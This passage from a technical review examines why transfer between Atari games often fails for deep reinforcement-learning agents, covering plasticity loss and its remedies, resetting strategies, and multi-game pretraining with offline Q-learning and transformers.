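Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's features to transfer better. Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong all have a mirror symmetry that a network could reuse, whereas the right action for a given screen changes from game to game. The researchers trained agents on one game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers, and trained them on another in runs of 20 million steps. The table shows average returns and standard deviations at the end of these runs.

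| Source → target | DQN, from scratch | DQN, with transfer | PPO, from scratch | PPO, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 4.90 ± 1.4 | 5.13 ± 0.4 | 4.73 ± 1.0 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 5.45 ± 0.1 | 5.13 ± 0.4 | 5.06 ± 0.2 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 ± 1.4 | 12.69 ± 0.4 | 2.12 ± 2.9 | −1.67 ± 0.6 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 ± 1.4 | 5.89 ± 1.9 | 2.12 ± 2.9 | −2.05 ± 3.6 |
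| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 ± 2.1 | 19.29 ± 3.0 | 15.72 ± 0.3 | 15.17 ± 4.0 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 ± 2.1 | 20.17 ± 2.3 | 15.72 ± 0.3 | 16.82 ± 1.5 |

The Space Invaders figures are too low to be game scores, because even random play earns more than 100 points. They are probably totals of clipped rewards.

DQN gained 1.30 in Breakout after Space Invaders, while PPO lost about 4 in Pong after either source, but each average comes from only three seeds. If the standard deviations describe the spread between seeds, DQN's gain is about 2.8 standard errors, barely enough to pass the usual 5% test with so few runs. PPO's losses are about 2.2 and 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain them. The clearest difference in the table is DQN's loss of 5.89 in Pong after Space Invaders, at 4.3 standard errors, which goes against the expected advantage.

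The paper attributes that loss to a change in the axis of symmetry. Space Invaders looks similar when mirrored left to right, and Pong when mirrored top to bottom. However, a change of axis alone can't explain the loss, because Breakout has the same axis as Space Invaders and DQN gained 0.91 in Pong after training on Breakout.

DQN and PPO also differ in how they explore and reuse experience, so the results show at most a correlation between the features and transfer. Halvagal and colleagues suggest training PPO with an extra loss that makes it group equivalent situations together. If PPO then transferred better, the features would be the likely cause. Learning from action probabilities does not rule out good transfer. Fine-tuning helped Rusu and colleagues' A3C agents in 2016, and it worked very well for Malagón and colleagues' PPO agents when the tasks were modes of one game.

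### How long to train on the source game

When Halvagal and colleagues trained on the source game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, they saw only neutral or negative transfer. They suspect many of the networks had lost some of their ability to learn. They did not measure that ability, so the networks may instead have learned features too specific to the source game. The experiment also used a single seed. Actor-Mimic's student networks likewise transferred worse after training for too long.

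Long source training does not always prevent transfer. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues' default players trained for 200 million steps and still adapted quickly to most variants of the same game. Specialised features may help when the target is so similar, or those networks may still have been able to learn. Saving networks at several points in source training and comparing both their transfer and their ability to learn unrelated tasks would help decide between these explanations, but neither study did this.

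### How a network stops learning

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), Nikishin, Oh and colleagues showed that a network can lose plasticity even when it does no exploring. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up'n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they recorded game situations and calculated how much reward followed. They then trained a separate network to predict these rewards for one policy after another.

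With each new task, the network took longer to reduce its error, even though the tasks were closely related and earlier training should have helped. A network that started each task with random weights did not slow down. Poor exploration could not have caused the slowdown, because the data were fixed.

One possible cause is that units become inactive, as they did above Norton's random layers. Most networks in these experiments use units called ReLUs, which output

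h = max(0, Σ w x + b),

where x are the inputs, w the weights and b a constant. When the sum is negative, the output is zero and the weights do not change. Suppose a unit has one input that is always 1, a weight of 0.5 and no constant. If a large error after a change of game lowers the weight by 0.8, it becomes −0.3. The unit now outputs zero for every screen, and no later error can raise the weight again. A unit with several inputs can recover if the layers below it change, but inactive units also block the corrections that would reach those layers.

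Large weights may be another cause. Many training methods make steps of roughly similar size whatever the size of the error. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 1 by only 1%. Nikishin and colleagues found that weights grew at very different rates across games. The overall size of the weights tripled within about 20 million frames in Enduro but took more than 200 million to triple in Robotank. However, penalising large weights hardly changed the overall score, even with the best of the six penalty strengths they tried. Growing weights may therefore be only a symptom, or the penalty may cause as much harm as it prevents. Farebrother and colleagues found such a penalty useful for transfer between game variants, but there it may have worked by reducing overfitting.

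### Rainbow on a cycle of games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent keeps its ability to learn as it moves between Atari games. A Rainbow agent played ten games in a fixed order, with 20 million frames on each, then repeated the cycle, so it returned to each game after 180 million frames of other games. It kept its weights and its memory of past play throughout. Some experiments lasted 2 billion frames and took 50 days. The researchers also used a shorter cycle of five games.

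The agent did fairly well on its first visits to the games. On later visits, it learned more slowly in most games and usually ended with a lower score. In some games, it eventually no longer improved at all. DQN also got worse when it cycled through ten games.

Forgetting can't fully explain this decline. An agent that forgot each game completely but could still learn would reach its first-visit level every time. As a baseline, Abbas and colleagues repeated the learning curve of a freshly initialised Rainbow agent for every visit. They did not train an agent and reset it at each switch, so the baseline does not show how much such an agent would vary between visits. Still, the repeated declines over five runs are hard to attribute to chance.

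Measurements inside the network also point to a loss of plasticity. By the tenth visit to Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, compared with 75% in an agent that played Alien throughout. The agent that cycled through games still made large errors, but the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, had almost vanished. Fewer than 1% of the units in the upper layers were active. The convolutional layers kept most of their activity, but they depended on gradients from the inactive layers above.

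Plasticity loss depended on how much the task changed. When Abbas and colleagues cycled an agent through modes of one game instead of different games, they saw no plasticity loss in Freeway, where the agent recovered faster when it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. They also saw none in Space Invaders, except perhaps in one mode. In Breakout, plasticity loss occurred, especially in modes where the player can steer or catch the ball. The Freeway and Space Invaders results agree with the strong transfer that Malagón and colleagues found between modes of those games.

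These experiments are most relevant to agents that have learned many games in a row. The agents did fairly well on their first visits to games, which suggests that 20 million frames of one other game did limited damage to later learning. In Schwarz and colleagues' results, the benefit of fine-tuning also declined gradually, disappearing only after five earlier games. Plasticity loss therefore seems unlikely to explain most transfer failures after short training on a single source game.

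### Keeping the units active

Abbas and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by replacing each ReLU with a concatenated ReLU, or CReLU. It has two outputs:

CReLU(x) = [max(0, x), max(0, −x)].

If x is −0.3, an ordinary ReLU outputs 0, while a CReLU outputs 0 and 0.3. Unless x is exactly zero, one of the CReLU's two outputs is positive, so an error can still change the weights through that output.

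With CReLU in place of ReLU, Rainbow maintained or improved its scores on later visits in all five games of the shorter cycle and in all ten Breakout modes. About half the outputs stayed active. CReLU's additional outputs give the network more weights, but a CReLU network with fewer weights than the original ReLU network also kept its plasticity, although it scored lower than the full-sized CReLU network. CReLU and ReLU agents scored about equally after training on a single game for 100 million frames, so CReLU is probably not better in general.

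However, the agent still had to relearn each game every time it returned to it, and Abbas and colleagues saw no sign that learning the other games helped with any of them. In three of the five games, the agent fell further and further behind one that played only that game for the same total time. Preventing plasticity loss therefore removed one obstacle to later learning but did not produce positive transfer.

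Forgetting can reduce transfer even when the agent never returns to the source game. Suppose the target game begins with a new kind of enemy but later resembles the source game. While a fine-tuned agent learns to deal with the enemy, it may overwrite the skills it would have used in the later part, and so gain little from a network that was suitable at the start.

### Separating lost plasticity from poor exploration

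An agent may also stop improving because it no longer tries new actions. This explanation is hard to rule out for Rainbow, which explores by adding noise to its weights. When a unit outputs zero, noise in its outgoing weights has no effect, so inactive units could weaken both learning and exploration.

Nikishin and colleagues designed plasticity injection to distinguish the two problems. They freeze the upper layers of a trained network and add two identical copies of those layers with new random weights. One copy can learn and the other stays frozen. The output becomes

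h_old(x) + h_new(x) − h_copy(x).

Suppose the old layers give an action a value of 3.0, and the learning copy and the fixed copy of the new layers both give it 0.4. The output is 3.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.0, so the agent plays exactly as before. The number of weights that training can change also stays the same. If training then raises the learning copy's output to 1.1, the total becomes 3.0 + 1.1 − 0.4 = 3.7. If an agent that had stopped improving now starts to learn again, lost plasticity most likely caused the stall. If it doesn't, the problem is probably something else, such as exploration.

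Progressive networks also freeze old layers and train new ones, but they are meant for learning several games, and their new column starts with its own random outputs. Resetting the upper layers would not work as a test either, because the agent's play would change abruptly and it might find better strategies by accident.

The researchers applied the test to Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimated values, in 57 games. Each run lasted 200 million frames, with injection after 25, 50 or 100 million. In Phoenix, the agent stopped improving without injection, and injection doubled the final score. Injecting earlier worked better, so the network had probably lost plasticity by about 25 million frames.

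In Assault, the agent got stuck at around 2,800 points, and plasticity injection did not help. A recording of a good player showed that enemies start to appear from the left and right at about that score, so the player has to shoot sideways. Shooting sideways had been useless until then, and the agent had learned not to do it. More plasticity couldn't solve the problem as long as the agent didn't try shooting sideways.

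| Effect of injection | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent improvement | 12 | Breakout, Phoenix, Space Invaders |
| Minor improvement | 18 | Krull, Seaquest, Video Pinball |
| Negligible | 24 | Freeway, Pong, Star Gunner |
| Worse | 3 | Assault, Demon Attack, Robotank |

Nikishin and colleagues sorted the games by looking at the learning curves and used three seeds per setting, so some of the small improvements may be due to chance. The benefit was greater with higher learning rates, smaller networks and more training updates per step of play, so experimenters can adjust any of these settings to limit plasticity loss during source training.

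Lost plasticity probably did not cause the loss in Pong after Space Invaders. Nikishin and colleagues estimate that the Space Invaders agent did not suffer from lost plasticity until about 100 million frames. The DQN agent in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* played Space Invaders for 10 million steps, or at most 40 million frames if each step covers four. This comparison assumes that a change of game does not reveal plasticity loss much earlier.

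Injection worked worst when the researchers replaced the whole network, which meant learning the visual features again. This result and the active convolutional layers in Rainbow suggest that it is better to keep the lower layers and give the upper ones new weights. But in Guillet and colleagues' experiments, copying layers from Video Pinball helped in Breakout only if the copied layers included the upper ones, so the layers that most need new weights may sometimes also contain the most useful knowledge.

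Nikishin and colleagues ran all their experiments within single games. In a transfer experiment, a researcher could fine-tune a network on the target game until it stops improving, then inject plasticity. Injecting it at the start would be less informative, because the frozen layers would still output values for the source game and the new layers would have to learn to cancel them.

### When remedies for plasticity loss are not enough

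Ahn and colleagues argue that plasticity loss does not fully explain negative transfer. In their experiment, robot-arm agents had to sweep an object into a hole, then push one past a wall, then close a window. They trained the agents with PPO and with SAC, a method that learns both a policy and action values. Agents trained from scratch with either method easily learned the second and third tasks. Agents fine-tuned after the sweeping task failed completely at pushing, but then did much better at closing the window.

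If the network had permanently lost its ability to learn, it should have failed at the third task too. Many units were inactive during the second task, which suggests plasticity loss, but the weights were still changing a lot, which suggests the opposite.

The researchers then tried four remedies: CReLU, resetting inactive units, and two penalties that keep the network's features or weights close to their initial state. With each one, the agent still succeeded at the pushing task much less often than an agent trained from scratch. Across a broader set of 780 two-task runs, negative transfer varied with the first task, the second task and the learning method. It was generally worse with PPO than with SAC.

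CReLU helped Rainbow on Atari much more than it helped the robot agents, perhaps because inactive units were the main problem after hundreds of millions of frames. The robot agents had trained on only one earlier task, for 3 million steps. Their weights may have been a bad starting point for the next task specifically, or the behaviour they had already learned may have kept them from finding rewards. Ahn and colleagues did not use plasticity injection, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

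### Reset and Distill

Their own solution avoids fine-tuning entirely. Reset & Distill uses one network to learn new tasks and another to store them:

1. Give the learning network random weights and train it on the new task.
2. Record situations from its play, along with its probabilities for each action.
3. Train the storage network to reproduce those probabilities, using the same kind of distillation loss as Actor-Mimic.
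4. During this training, also rehearse saved examples from earlier tasks, so that the storage network does not forget them.
5. Save a small sample from the new task and reset the learning network.

The storage network does not help the learning network, so a bad earlier task can't affect the next one. Ahn and colleagues tested this on sequences of eight robot tasks. The table shows success rates on newly learned tasks minus the rates when training from scratch, in percentage points. The "hard" sequence combines tasks that had shown negative transfer when trained in pairs.

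| Method | Easy, SAC | Easy, PPO | Hard, SAC | Hard, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −9.6 | −37.9 | −50.0 | −62.4 |
| Rehearsal with CReLU | −19.6 | −32.5 | −55.8 | −61.0 |
| Rehearsal with feature penalty | −11.7 | −7.5 | −50.3 | −46.2 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.2 | +2.5 | −4.1 | +2.5 |

The rehearsal methods also fine-tune one network, but they penalise changes to its behaviour on earlier tasks. Fine-tuning alone lost performance outside the hard sequence too. With eight randomly selected tasks in random order, it lost 19.3 points with SAC and 42.5 with PPO.

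Values near zero are expected from Reset & Distill because it learns every task from scratch. This prevents both negative and positive transfer, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. The method's success doesn't show what went wrong in fine-tuning, because a reset removes inactive units, unsuitable features and old behaviors at once.

These figures come from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, not from Atari. A smaller experiment that also found negative transfer used DeepMind Control, another set of physics simulations. The slides for the later version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), mention additional results from Atari, but according to the paper's abstract, the main evidence from long sequences still comes from Meta-World. Always resetting would probably be a poor choice for modes of Freeway or Space Invaders,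 where fine-tuning saves so much training.

### Choosing whether to reset

*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that chooses a starting point for each new task. The candidates are the network from the previous task, a network with random weights, and a "meta learner" that combines what the agent learned on all earlier tasks. The method runs each candidate briefly on the new task and compares the rewards. If the meta learner does best, the agent either copies its weights or imitates its actions early in training. Otherwise, the agent starts from the better of the other two.

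Imitation matters for agents such as DQN, because the meta learner stores action probabilities instead of values. The agent's usual loss L₀ then has an additional term:

L = L₀ + λ E[ KL(π_meta ‖ π_Q) ].

π_meta is the meta learner's policy, π_Q is the policy implied by the agent's action values, and KL measures how much they differ. The weight λ controls how strongly the agent imitates the meta learner. The agent imitates it only early in training, so it can later stop following the meta learner's policy where that policy does not suit the new task.

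The paper also proposes measuring the difference between two tasks by comparing either their best policies or their correct action values. These measures can disagree. For example, if two games are identical except that one gives double the rewards, their best policies are the same but their action values differ. Computing either measure requires good solutions to both tasks, so neither can help an agent choose its starting point for a game it has not yet learned.

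The brief trial avoids that problem, but it essentially compares zero-shot scores, which may not predict how well a network will learn. Actor-Mimic's early lead in Robotank, for example, turned into a clear loss. The trial could also miss a good candidate in a game with rare rewards, where all the candidates might score zero even if one already has features that would make learning much faster. A more reliable test would train each candidate for a while and compare how fast it improves, though this would use up some of the practice that transfer is supposed to save.

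## Pretraining one player on many games

Resetting a network removes everything it learned on the first game, including anything useful. Researchers have also tried making early training so varied that the network can't depend on the peculiarities of one game. Actor-Mimic (2015) used 13 games for this and had mixed results on new ones. Since then, larger networks and more varied data have greatly improved image and language models, and several groups have tested whether the same approach works for Atari, training a single network on as many as 50 source games.

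Two studies from 2022 seem to contradict each other. Pretraining on ten games made little difference on new games in one study, while pretraining on 40 games clearly helped in the other. The studies also differed in ways other than the number of games.

### Ten games and the agent's own play

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained one Rainbow agent on up to ten Atari games at once. The agent kept a separate memory of past play for each game, and each update used samples from several of them. After one million steps, the researchers fine-tuned the agent separately on Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. They used 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, and ten random seeds for each game.

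They were mainly interested in meta-learning, which trains a network specifically to adapt quickly, so they compared ordinary pretraining with two such methods. Reptile trains on one game at a time, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained ones. PEARL gives the network a summary of recent play and adapts by updating that summary while the weights stay fixed.

None of the three methods consistently beat training from scratch, and results varied a lot between games. After pretraining on ten source games, the Reptile agent had a clear advantage in Assault but fell behind the agent trained from scratch in Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. In some games the pretrained agents played better than chance before any fine-tuning, so some of what they had learned carried over. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network worked about as well as keeping only its convolutional layers and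 giving the rest random weights.

Mandi and colleagues warn that ten games may be too few to learn features that suit new ones. The number of games can't be the whole explanation, because ten source tasks were enough in RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Fine-tuned agents learned new RLBench tasks much better than agents trained from scratch, but every task used the same arm, and the agents had demonstrations of the source tasks. Pretraining for 100 million steps on up to 10,000 levels of the platform game Coinrun also helped agents on new levels.

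The Atari agents had a hundredth of that practice. Divided equally among ten games, that is 100,000 steps per game, no more than they got on each target game during fine-tuning. An agent still plays most Atari games badly after so little training, so the pretrained network had probably learned little worth transferring.

The comparison also put the pretrained agents at a disadvantage. They had 18 outputs in every game, and any that a game didn't need did nothing. Agents trained from scratch had only the target game's actions. Pong has six actions, one of which is to do nothing, so a pretrained agent choosing outputs at random would do nothing 72% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent trained from scratch. With only 100,000 steps, those wasted moves could matter.

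### Forty games of recorded play

In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) trained their network on the DQN Replay Dataset, which records the screens, actions and rewards of DQN agents as they learned each game separately. Learning from a fixed dataset like this, without playing, is called offline reinforcement learning.

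Ordinary Q-learning often fails offline because its target uses the highest estimated value of any action. If the estimate for an action is too high, an agent that plays the game will eventually try that action, receive less reward than predicted and lower the estimate. An offline agent can't correct its estimates this way for actions missing from the recordings, and the error spreads to the estimated values of earlier situations.

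Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, counters this with an extra term in the loss:

L = α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + L_TD.

Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, L_TD is the usual Q-learning error, and α sets the strength of the extra term. If the recorded action has a value of 1 and an untried action has a value of 3, the bracketed term is log(e¹ + e³) − 1, or about 2.13. Training can reduce it by lowering the untried action's value and raising the recorded action's value.

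Earlier attempts to use CQL with large networks on many games had performed poorly. Kumar and colleagues switched to ResNets, a family of deep networks from image recognition. They also had the network predict a distribution of future rewards instead of one number, and rescaled its features to a fixed length. The network had up to 80 million weights and a separate output layer for each of the 40 games, which shared all other layers. In the source games, predicting a distribution raised the median score from 59.5% to 98.9% of human level. Without the conservative term, the median was 11.1%.

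The network did more than copy the DQN agents in the recordings. When it learned from only the first fifth of each recording, it reached 78% of human level, while the agents averaged 51% in that portion. Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

To test transfer, the researchers kept the trained visual layers and gave the later layers random weights. They then fine-tuned the network on Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, none of which it had seen, using 1% of a recorded DQN run for each. It scored 45% higher on average than the same kind of network trained from random weights on the same recordings.

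In another test, the pretrained agent learned new variants of Breakout, Freeway and Hero through its own play. After 3 million frames, it did much better than an agent trained from scratch, and also better than a DQN agent that had trained on the variant for about 16 times as long. But the default versions of all three games were among the 40 source games, so this is transfer within a game, which had already worked well in several earlier experiments.

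In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also tested whether pretrained networks could learn an entirely new game, Space Invaders, by playing it. None of the networks they tried worked well.

### What could account for the difference

The table compares the ten-game experiment with the 40-game experiment on new titles.

| | Rainbow, 10 games | Scaled Q-learning, 40 games |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 1 million steps of the agent's own play | Up to 2 billion recorded decisions |
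| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet with up to 80 million weights |
| Data from each target game | 100,000 steps of the agent's own play | About 500,000 recorded decisions |
| Baseline | Rainbow with the game's own actions | Same network design and method |
| Pretraining runs for the main result | One for each set of games, apparently | One |
| Benefit on new games | Little or none | 45% on average |

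In the failed attempt at Space Invaders, the pretraining stayed the same and mainly the source of the target data changed. This suggests that the outcome depends mostly on whether the agent learns from recorded play or from its own, though one preliminary trial isn't enough to confirm it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agent did not explore well enough, which is not a problem when it learns from recordings.

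The 1% sample comes from an entire DQN run, so it includes situations and moves from late in training, when the recorded player was skilled. An agent with only 100,000 steps of its own play may never reach such situations. Good visual features can help it learn from a reward once it has found one, but they don't guide its exploration.

The amount of pretraining probably matters as well. The 40-game network had access to 2,000 times as much experience in total and 500 times as much per game. The effect of the number of games is unclear. Mandi and colleagues saw similar results with five and ten source games, but each agent had only a million steps of pretraining in total, so little practice per game that neither number was likely to help much. Kumar and colleagues tested transfer only from the full set of 40.

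A larger network can hold features for more games, but it may overfit when trained from scratch on only half a million decisions, which would make pretraining look more valuable than it is. A small network trained from scratch on the same recordings would be a useful additional baseline, because an experimenter with no pretrained network could use a smaller one.

### The Multi-Game Decision Transformer

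The five test games and the 1% recordings came from an earlier paper, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022). It used a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 200 million weights. The network learned to predict play as a sequence, much as those models predict text, instead of estimating values by Q-learning. For each moment in a game, it received 36 patches of the screen, followed by the total future reward, the action and the immediate reward. It learned to predict each of the last three from everything before it.

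Because the recordings contained both good and bad play, simply imitating them would give mediocre results. When the trained model plays, it first chooses a total future reward R, with probability proportional to

P(R) exp( κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) ),

and then an action that fits this choice. P(R) is the model's own prediction, κ is 10, and R runs from −20 to 100. Suppose the model gives a total of 10 a probability of 90% and a total of 60 a probability of 10%. The exponential factor is about 64 times larger for 60, which raises its probability to 88%. The model then plays as the better recorded players did in similar situations. Totals that it considers practically impossible remain unlikely.

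After training on 41 games, the decision transformer averaged 126% of human level on them. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the five held-out games and compared it with networks pretrained in other ways. One network had learned to distinguish the next frame from unrelated frames, another had learned to fill in missing parts of a sequence, and a third had learned both to fill in missing parts and to predict actions. The decision transformer did best in all five games, and larger versions did better than smaller ones.

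These results don't show how much the transformer gained from pretraining, because the only agent trained from scratch used CQL. The difference could come from the learning method. Later results from Kumar and colleagues show how much the method can matter. Their pretrained network scored 82% higher than earlier pretraining methods but only 45% higher than its counterpart trained from scratch. If both percentages refer to the same averages, the counterpart beat those earlier methods by about 26% without pretraining.

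The five test games also resembled some of the source games. Lee and colleagues chose the test games to represent common types, such as mazes, ball games and shooting games. The model had already trained on Demon Attack, which is similar to Space Invaders, and on Breakout, which is similar to Pong. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of transfer to a new game of a familiar type, but not to an unfamiliar type of game.

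### Gato and Boxing

Pretraining on recorded play does not always produce positive transfer. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Zolna and colleagues trained a transformer called Gato to imitate recorded behaviour in Atari games, robotics, conversation and many other tasks. They held out four tasks, then fine-tuned the model on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Pretraining helped on the three tasks from outside Atari but not on the Atari game Boxing. To explain this, they pointed to the differences in visuals, controls and strategy that Rusu and colleagues had described in 2016.

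Poor exploration can't explain this result, since the demonstrations showed the model what to do. However, Boxing may be a bad game for detecting transfer because it is unusually easy to learn by imitation. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a network that only copied moves recorded early in DQN's training scored 95 out of a possible 100 in Boxing but did badly in most other games. If a model can learn a game from a few demonstrations, pretraining can't improve it much. In any case, a result from one game is weak evidence about the other Atari games.

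### Which training task carries over

The studies differ in their networks and data, so they can't show which pretraining task produces the most useful features. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Stooke, Lee and colleagues made an early attempt at multi-game pretraining using augmented temporal contrast (ATC). They trained visual layers on eight Atari games to match each frame with a slightly later one, then used those layers for reinforcement learning in the same games. Results were mixed, and a wider network helped somewhat. When they trained on seven games and tested on the eighth, performance fell but did not disappear, which indicates limited transfer.

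Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a wide range of training tasks under the same conditions. Their benchmark, Atari-PB, uses a ResNet-50 and 10 million recorded transitions from 50 games, or 200,000 per game. After pretraining, they froze the visual layers and trained new layers above them on two groups of new games:

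- The near group contains ten games of familiar types, including Pong, Assault, Alien and Seaquest.
- The far group contains Basic Math, Human Cannonball, Klax, Othello and Surround, whose tasks are unlike those of the source games.

The new layers were trained either to imitate 50,000 expert moves or with Rainbow on 50,000 steps of the agent's own play. The table gives interquartile means over three seeds. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is the score of a fully trained DQN in the near games or, in the far games, of a Rainbow agent trained for 2 million steps.

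| Pretraining task | What the network learns to do | Near, expert moves | Near, own play | Far, expert moves | Far, own play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps random visual layers | 3 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Masked images (MAE) | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 3 | 10 | 26 | 4 |
| Image matching (CURL) | Match two altered copies of the same image | 9 | 10 | 35 | 14 |
| Masked video (SiamMAE) | Fill in a later image using an earlier one | 14 | 13 | 50 | 11 |
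| Temporal matching (ATC) | Match an image with one from slightly later | 16 | 13 | 54 | 8 |
| Temporal matching with a distractor (R3M) | Do the same while rejecting an image from later still | 16 | 15 | 48 | 11 |
| Behavioural cloning | Predict the recorded player's action | 23 | 13 | 44 | 7 |
| Self-prediction (SPR) | Predict future features from the current image and the actions | 16 | 17 | 40 | 7 |
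| Inverse dynamics | Infer the action taken between two successive images | 22 | 13 | 53 | 16 |
| Decision transformer | Predict the action that goes with a given future reward | 21 | 9 | 42 | 14 |
| CQL, one value | Estimate the average future reward of each action | 20 | 18 | 39 | 7 |
| CQL, distribution | Estimate the range of future rewards of each action | 19 | 16 | 49 | 6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that learning about objects and motion helps in all kinds of games, while learning about actions and rewards helps mainly in similar ones. The results with expert moves roughly fit this. In the near games, the methods that use recorded actions or rewards average 20, compared with 16 for the video methods. In the far games, the video methods average 51, compared with 46 for methods that use actions and 43 for those that also use rewards.

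The pattern mostly disappears when the agents learn from their own play. The same three groups then average between 13.5 and 14.3 in the near games and between 9 and 10 in the far ones. CQL, which learns from rewards, scores highest in the near games, although the paper claims that such training is of limited use there.

Inverse dynamics is also an exception. Kim and colleagues group it with the methods that learn about a specific task, but it comes first or second in three of the four columns, including both columns for the far games. This may be because it depends on neither rewards nor good play. The network only has to recognise what the player's move changed on the screen.

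The far scores depend on only a few games. In Klax, no pretrained network reached more than about 3% of the Rainbow agent's score, and in Othello every imitating agent, including the one with random visual layers, outscored the Rainbow agent. An interquartile mean drops most such extremes, so the averages for expert moves largely reflect the other three games.

Random frozen layers are also a weak baseline because they can be hard to learn from, as in Norton's experiments. The video methods did only slightly better than a network trained entirely from scratch, although that network had the advantage of being able to adjust every layer. However, a network with just three convolutional layers often beat the ResNet-50 when both learned from scratch through their own play. This strengthens the suspicion that large networks make poor baselines when data are scarce.

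The recordings also affect transfer. When Kim and colleagues pretrained only on data from more skilled play, scores in the source games generally rose, but scores in the far games fell for most methods. Skilled players tend to repeat the same patterns, so their recordings show fewer situations. Using ten times as much data likewise helped mainly in the source games, though the researchers could make only a tenth as many passes through the larger collection.

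Methods that fill in hidden parts of an image did relatively badly in games with tiny objects and well in games with large ones. If a mask covers a ball of one or two pixels, the method can't infer the ball's position from the rest of the image. Frame translators had similar trouble with small balls.

### Inferring the player's actions

Venuto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets*, use inverse dynamics for a different purpose, which is to turn video of people playing a game into training data. Such video is often easy to find but rarely includes a record of which buttons the players pressed, so a network has to infer them from the picture.

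Their method, Action Limited Pretraining or ALPT, uses complete recordings of the source games. For the target game, it has a large recording in which only 10,000 steps, about 12 minutes of play, include the actions. It works in three steps:

1. Train a transformer on all the steps with known actions, from both source and target games, to infer the actions in a short sequence of frames.
2. Use this network to fill in the missing actions in the target recording.
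3. Train a decision transformer on the source recordings and the completed target recording, then fine-tune both networks on the target game alone.

Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the network can use the frames that follow the action. If the player's ship moves left between two frames, the player probably pushed the joystick left. This relation doesn't depend on the purpose of the move, so it can hold in two games with very different rewards. Some actions, such as pushing against a wall, have no visible effect, but mistakes about these usually matter less.

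Venuto and colleagues tested the method with Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. It improved scores by up to five times over the alternatives, which included pretraining a decision transformer on several games without inferring the missing actions. Even a single source game helped, including one that shared no actions with the target. The researchers suggest that a general model for inferring actions, with a specialised player for each game, may be more efficient than one general player.

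This set-up, however, is quite different from learning a new game through play. The target recording contains 100 million steps with their rewards, and all but 0.01% of its actions are missing. ALPT reduces the need for labelled actions, but a person or program must still have played the target game at length. ALPT infers the missing actions from changes on the screen, while pretrained world models predict what the screen will show after an action.

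### Modern games and general-purpose models

Most recent work on training one player for many games has moved from Atari to commercial games. NitroGen (Magne and colleagues, 2026) learned by imitation from recordings of many such games. Pretraining improved success rates on held-out games by an average of 10–25% over training from scratch, and by 52% at best. These gains are relative, so a 25% gain would raise a success rate from 40% to 50%. The benefit is fairly modest for so much pretraining, but more consistent than many of the Atari results.

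A controlled study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) may help explain why. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, the study compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. More data improved play in the source games, while more variety improved transfer to related worlds but had little effect in distant ones. Early improvements carried over widely, apparently because the model was learning to use the controls, but later ones were confined to the source games and similar games.

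Modern games share many conventions, so knowing the controls can help in a new one. Atari games share much less, because a joystick with one button is simple and its effects differ from game to game. If the same two phases occur in Atari, most of the pretraining would go into knowledge that helps only in similar games. This would fit the strong results on variants, but nobody has repeated the 120-way comparison on Atari.

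Some newer systems do test transfer to Atari. ViGaL (2025) is a vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning on simple games such as Snake. Its developers report that, without any practice on Atari games, it played them better than the model they started with. That original model had already learned from a huge collection of text and images, which may well include descriptions and screenshots of Atari games, so it is a fairer baseline than random play.

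REGENT, also described in the survey, adapts to a held-out game such as Ms. Pac-Man without changing any weights. It searches a set of demonstrations for situations similar to the current one and gives them, with the recorded actions, to a pretrained policy. This again relies on someone else's play, and demonstrations recorded before a rule change could mislead the policy.

General-purpose models have the broadest pretraining, but they are often too slow for action games. When games kept running while a model computed its next move, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four benchmarks fell by 34.5 points to 17.6. Gamer, a much smaller model pretrained on gameplay, lost 4.4 points and scored 29.5. In another test reported in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 19 seconds per response. An Atari agent that acts every four frames makes about 285 decisions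 in that time.

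## Transferring a model of how games behave

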